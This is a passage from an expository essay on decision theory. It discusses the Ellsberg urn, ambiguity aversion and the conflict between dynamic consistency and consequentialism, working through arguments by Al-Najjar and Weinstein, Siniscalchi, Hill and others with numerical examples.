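If the agent pays, its best plan is to bet on red, which gives (0, 1, 1) minus S and is worth 2/3 − S. If it does not pay, its best plan is to bet on black, worth 1/3. It therefore pays whenever S is below 1/3. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same choice between black and red whether or not it paid, except that having paid lowers every outcome by S. Yet it bets on red if S was 0.3 and on black if S was 0.4. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a rational agent should be embarrassed to treat identical situations differently.

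Siniscalchi replies that the cost only determines which branch of the decision tree the agent enters. The agent would bet on red in one branch and black in the other even if S were zero, and would make the same bet whether the payment was 0.1 or 0.3. The example therefore differs from the ordinary sunk-cost error, in which a person persists with something because of what they have already spent on it.

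The reply doesn't resolve the underlying complaint, because a prize on yellow still affects the bet after the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine telling the agent that it planned to bet on red because red and yellow hedged each other, and that the hedge is now gone. They would then ask why it discards some priors in one branch but keeps them in the other. Siniscalchi answers that the approach consists in letting the context matter, so objecting to that merely expresses a preference for consequentialism. His answer shows that the approach is coherent, but gives the agent no further reason to follow it.

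### The same information, with and without ambiguity

Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings and gives an example he considers more forceful. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and at most 30 are red. As before, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow and then bets on black or red.

When yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black. Black is at least as likely as red under every prior, so the agent keeps them all, and after the news P(black) can be anything from 1/2 to 1. When yellow pays 1, betting on red is an optimal plan. Red is as likely as black only under the prior with 30 red balls, so an agent with this plan must discard all the others, which leaves it with even odds and no ambiguity.

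When yellow pays 1, betting on red and betting on black are equally good at the start, but the example does not depend on this tie. If there could be up to 33 red balls, the agent would strictly prefer the plan to bet on red and would end up with P(black) between about 0.48 and 0.5. This range would still be far narrower than when yellow pays nothing.

This conflicts with the usual understanding of ambiguity. Ellsberg described ambiguity as depending on the amount and quality of the agent's information, which is the same in both cases. The prize that the agent missed or the zero that it avoided doesn't seem to count as extra information because, as Siniscalchi points out, the agent was never uncertain about what yellow would pay.

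The difference between a narrower and a wider set of priors also appears in the agent's behaviour. A defender might say that the set merely represents the agent's preferences, as Siniscalchi himself describes such sets, so a narrower set need not mean that the agent thinks it has learned more. But suppose that after the news someone unexpectedly offers the agent a new bet that pays 1 on red. In the urn with at most 30 red balls, the agent would value this bet at 1/2 if yellow would have paid 1, but at 0 if yellow would have paid nothing.

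### Planning before updating

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the rules are circular. People normally update their beliefs to find out what to do, but an agent using these rules must already know its best plan before it can update. In their view, following the rules amounts to little more than making a plan and sticking to it. An expected-utility agent can wait for the news and solve only the problem that remains, which may be far easier than planning for every contingency.

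Hanany and Klibanoff show that when several plans are equally good, an agent can update without relying on which one it chose by keeping only the priors that would be acceptable under every one of those plans. The agent must still work out the best plans in advance, and this version of the rule can remove ambiguity altogether. In one example, the updated probability of a state lies between 0.125 and 0.6 under one optimal plan and between 0.6 and 7/9 under another, so an agent that disregards which plan it chose is left with exactly 0.6.

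The rule does more than repeat the plan, since the agent can also use its updated beliefs to value bets it never planned for. But dependence on the old plan is hardest to justify for these bets. When someone offers the agent a new bet on red, it has no plan for that bet to keep, yet the value it places on the bet still depends on a yellow prize it can no longer win.

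## Does the conflict show that ambiguity aversion is irrational?

Ambiguity aversion has drawbacks for naive, sophisticated and plan-keeping agents alike. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this as evidence that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake even in a single bet, where no news arrives.

### The regret test

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, a choice is irrational if people regret it once they have seen it analysed. The conjunction fallacy is clearly irrational by this test. People often judge an event to be less likely than a more specific event that it includes, but they feel embarrassed when someone explains the error. Charness, Karni and Levin found in 2008 that people make the error much less often when they can earn a small reward or discuss the question with others.

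Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that someone who is comfortable with their choices after seeing only Ellsberg's four bets should also consider what the same preferences lead to when information arrives. In their view, defenders of a theory of rational choice have to accept everything that follows from it, so they cannot call the choices among the four bets rational and ignore the two-stage game.

Siniscalchi accepts the test but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He rejects naive planning, but sees no principle of rationality that requires everyone to find the other agents' behaviour embarrassing. An agent that has seen the analysis and keeps its preferences has passed the test. He says that a theorist who still objects is expressing a personal preference for dynamic consistency.

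He is right about what this test can establish. It makes rationality depend on how each person reacts to the examples, so the examples alone cannot show that ambiguity aversion is irrational for everyone or that it is rational for anyone.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein deny that the dispute is only about taste or the meaning of "rational". Economists often model agents as ambiguity-averse but otherwise able to work out perfect savings plans and investment portfolios. If Ellsberg's choices just reflect a common bias, there is little reason to assume that people with that bias are fully rational in everything else. A model that uses ambiguity aversion to explain the high returns on shares would then have no better foundation than any other explanation that fits the data.

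### A habit learned from rigged bets

If Ellsberg's choices are a mistake, Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make it by applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Someone who buys a used car or bets on a horse often deals with people who know more or can influence the outcome. The game theorist Roger Myerson noted that people usually offer bets only when they have special information, so subjects may respond to an experimenter's offer as they would to anyone else's. Avoiding unknown odds is sensible when an opponent might exploit them, but nobody in the laboratory can do so.

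A maxmin agent behaves exactly as if it had such an opponent. It values (0, 1, 0) as if the opponent had seen its bet and then put only 30 red balls in the urn, and (1, 0, 1) as if the opponent had put in 50. The opponent couldn't change the value of (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1), because the number of black balls is fixed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a theorem that extends this interpretation to nearly all theories of ambiguity aversion.

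The same idea can explain how people respond to news. Ozdenoren and Peck (2008) studied games in which a hostile opponent can alter the urn, and found that the best response to news depends on when the opponent can do this. For example, a player who thinks the opponent may act more than once can have good reason to behave like the sophisticated agent.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also ask what an ambiguity-averse agent is being cautious about. If probabilities only describe a person's own beliefs, there is no true probability for the agent to get wrong. They prefer the mathematician Émile Borel's view that an event's true probability is the one the best-informed people would agree on. On that view, an agent who doesn't know the true probability has reason to be cautious only if a better-informed person might act against them, and the way to model that situation is with game theory rather than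 by assuming a special taste for known odds.

They cite Halevy's experiment on two-stage lotteries as evidence. By their account, 96% of the subjects who valued these lotteries by their overall odds were neutral towards ambiguity, while 95% of those who did not were averse to it. They infer that people who reason well about chance can also tell when the habit does not apply. However, the same correlation would appear if some people simply disliked several layers of uncertainty, so it does not show that either attitude is a mistake.

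Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that the vast majority of subjects, from many countries, age groups and backgrounds, are all misapplying a habit. This objection is weak because a habit that is useful almost everywhere should also be widespread. His stronger point is that some experimenters, including Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008), have tried to control for such habits. If the habit explains ambiguity aversion, the aversion should fade once people are convinced that nobody could have rigged the bet, whereas a basic dislike of unknown odds should persist.

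### How common is the preference?

Siniscalchi's "vast majority" may also be too high. Dembo and colleagues analysed the choices of 154 people who had each divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at different prices. Only one asset had known odds, so they could avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the other two.

For each subject, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much they would have to shrink the budgets to make the choices fit a given theory. A smaller reduction means a better fit. They compared two theories:

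- In the ambiguity model, subjects weigh the best and worst cases for the two ambiguous states. Maxmin expected utility is a special case.
- In the single-probability model, subjects treat all three states as equally likely and prefer better chances of higher payoffs, but need not maximise expected utility.

The ambiguity model fitted better for 42.9% of subjects, and the single-probability model fitted better for 44.8%. The first figure is not a count of ambiguity-averse people, because the ambiguity model also allows people to like ambiguity. The second group does not consist of people who maximise expected utility.

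Dembo and colleagues found that subjects departed from expected utility by about as much in an otherwise identical experiment with known probabilities. Unknown odds therefore cannot be the main reason people depart from it, though they do give ambiguity models more behaviour to explain. The near-even split is evidence against the preference being almost universal. It does not show whether people who have the preference would regret it, because subjects received no news in this experiment and nobody explained the consequences to them.

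### Fitting the priors to the news

Another defence is that a rational agent should satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, but ambiguity aversion does not always prevent this. It rests on Epstein and Schneider's result that a maxmin agent can satisfy both if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

A set of priors is rectangular if combining the probability of the news from one prior with the conditional probabilities from another always gives a prior in the set. Whether this holds depends on the news as well as the set.

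Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is black. Every prior in the set used so far gives black a probability of 1/3. If the ball is not black, the probability of red is between 3/8 and 5/8. Multiplying any of these values by 2/3, the chance that the ball is not black, gives a probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12. The resulting priors are all in the original set, so the set is rectangular for this news. The agent can be averse to the ambiguity about red and yellow and still carry out its plans.

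The same set is not rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. With 50 red balls, the probability of "not yellow" is 3/4. With 30 red balls, the probability of black given "not yellow" is 4/7. Combining the two gives P(black) = 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7, or about 51 black balls out of 120, but the agent knows that there are 40.

The agent could still make the set of priors rectangular by adding the missing ones. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017) explore this approach in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability of black given "not yellow" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. Once the agent allows every combination of these two probabilities, P(black) ranges from 7/12 × 4/9 = 7/27 to 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7.

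| Act (black, red, yellow) | Value with the original set | Value with the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 7/27 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 4/7 |

The agent now plans to bet on black in both versions of the game, and still wants to after hearing "not yellow". But it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices, because 7/12 is more than 4/7. The two bets with known odds have lost value, while the two ambiguous bets have kept theirs. The agent has become consistent by treating the one thing it knew about the urn as uncertain. It would even prefer a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of winning to a bet on black.

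Requiring P(black) to be 1/3 does not help, because Riedel and colleagues show that the set of priors can then be rectangular only if it contains a single prior. A different rectangular set would not restore Ellsberg's choices either, since the agent would then satisfy both principles and face the original contradiction.

Riedel and colleagues regard the extra priors as a sign of sophistication, because the agent foresees that it would otherwise change its mind and adjusts its beliefs to prevent this. Under their axioms, the agent can also use a smaller rectangular set within the enlarged one, and the added priors never widen its beliefs after the news. But the agent starts to doubt the number of black balls before any news arrives, and only because of the news it expects.

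Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover how to respond to any information the agent might receive. Learning that a ball is not yellow is not unusual, so they do not think theorists can exclude this case just because it causes trouble.

The smooth model has similar limits. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found that a smooth-model agent can satisfy both principles if there is no ambiguity about which news will arrive, or none about what remains uncertain afterwards. If both are ambiguous, the agent's attitude to ambiguity must not change when every payoff rises by the same amount of utility, and its beliefs must meet a condition similar to rectangularity. Their theorem assumes that at least two states remain possible whichever news arrives, so it does not directly cover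 this urn, where yellow is a single state. But the contradiction in the two-stage game applies to any smooth-model agent that makes Ellsberg's choices.

A suitable set of priors also helps only if the agent keeps using it. Yan (2026) points out in *The Price of Relearning* that organisations often build a new set when data arrive. In one example, the probability of a hypothesis starts between 0.3 and 0.7, and prior-by-prior updating on favourable evidence moves this range to about 0.63 to 0.90. A gamble that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true and −1 if it is false then has a lowest expected value of about 0.26, so the agent would choose a safe payoff of 0.3. If the agent instead builds a new range of 0.7 to 0.9 around its updated best estimate, the gamble's lowest expected value is 0.4, so it gambles. Each update may be statistically sound, but rebuilding the set has reversed the plan.

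### What the agent expects to hear

Hill argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2013, published 2020) that theorists have tested consistency against the wrong information. His example is an investor in a drug company whose only product has a known one-third chance of performing regularly and unknown chances of performing well or badly. These outcomes correspond to drawing a black, red or yellow ball from the urn, respectively.

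The usual argument treats the choice between (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) as a choice of what to do on hearing "not yellow". Hill points out that this is correct only if the agent expects to hear "yellow" or "not yellow" and nothing else. If it might also hear nothing before it bets, the choice is a plan for that case too. The agent could then prefer black after "not yellow" but red after silence. An initial preference for either color would agree with one of these later preferences and disagree with the other.

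He therefore defines dynamic consistency in terms of the messages the agent thinks it might receive. If one act is at least as good as another after every such message, it must be at least as good at the start. If it is also strictly better after at least one message, it must be strictly better at the start.

Hill's first proposition shows how to construct beliefs that satisfy this condition. The agent averages the sets of priors it expects to have after each message, weighting each set by the probability of its message. These weights can be ambiguous too. An agent with these beliefs can make Ellsberg's choices without violating either principle.

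For example, suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow if a fair coin lands heads, and hears nothing if it lands tails. For simplicity, let the probability of "not yellow" be 2/3 when it gets news. The agent expects to keep its original priors if it hears nothing and to update them prior by prior otherwise. At the start, the agent shows Ellsberg's pattern, valuing (1, 0, 0) at about 0.31 and (0, 1, 0) at 0.27, but (1, 0, 1) at only 0.61 and (0, 1, 1) at 0.64.

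Hill's construction removes the conflict, but it does not fully preserve what the agent knows. The ambiguity that black acquires after "not yellow" also makes its initial probability ambiguous. In the coin example, P(black) ranges from about 0.31 to 0.36. In Hill's example, the investor's initial probability of regular performance ranges from 5/18 to 17/36, although the evidence implies it is exactly 1/3.

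### When the agent knows what it will hear

In the coin example, Ellsberg's pattern disappears if the chance of silence falls below about 11%. The harder case for Hill is an agent that is certain it will learn only whether the ball is yellow.

Hill's second proposition covers this case. If a dynamically consistent agent expects to learn which of several mutually exclusive events has occurred, its initial set of priors must be rectangular for that information, so it cannot make Ellsberg's choices. Hill also concludes that a dynamically consistent agent that does make Ellsberg's choices must expect some other information. The critic therefore has to show that the agent both has Ellsberg's preferences and expects exactly the information in the critic's example.

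This is a fair demand when nobody has told the agent what it will learn. Under the rules of the two-stage game, however, the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. An agent that understands and believes these rules but still makes Ellsberg's choices violates one of the two principles even on Hill's definition. His reply therefore doesn't justify those choices in this game, but it does allow the agent to make them when it expects no news and drop them when it expects to learn whether the ball is yellow. Such an agent values the same payoffs differently depending on what it expects to learn, much like an agent that does not satisfy reduction.

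Hill applies the same idea to the refusal of free information, which Siniscalchi explains as a way to commit. The usual argument assumes the agent has the same priors whether it accepts or refuses the information. Hill compares the decision to buying insurance, where the choice of policy can change the probability of damage. Agreeing to receive information changes what the agent expects to believe later, so it may also change what a consistent agent believes now.

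He proves that a dynamically consistent agent will never have a reason to refuse the information, whatever bets are available, if and only if every prior it would have after accepting is also in the set it would have after refusing. Suppose the investor already expects to learn whether performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. If she would learn both, she accepts. If the new information would replace what she expected to learn, she may refuse, because accepting means giving that up.

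This explanation does not work as well for the urn. Suppose the agent has its original set of priors when it expects no news, and someone offers to tell it whether the ball is yellow. If it accepts, its new set must be rectangular. The new set must also lie within the original one, where P(black) is always 1/3, to guarantee that the agent never refuses the offer. Only a set with a single prior meets both conditions, so the agent would have to settle on an exact number of red balls just because it agreed to learn whether the ball is yellow.

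If the agent adopted the enlarged set instead, it would refuse the news in both versions of the game. Accepting would reduce the value of its prospects from 1/3 to 7/27 when yellow pays nothing, and from 2/3 to 7/12 when yellow pays 1. The sophisticated agent with the original priors refused only in the second version. The news would not replace anything else the agent expected to learn. The agent would lose only its certainty about the number of black balls, and hearing whether the ball is yellow gives it no reason to doubt that number.
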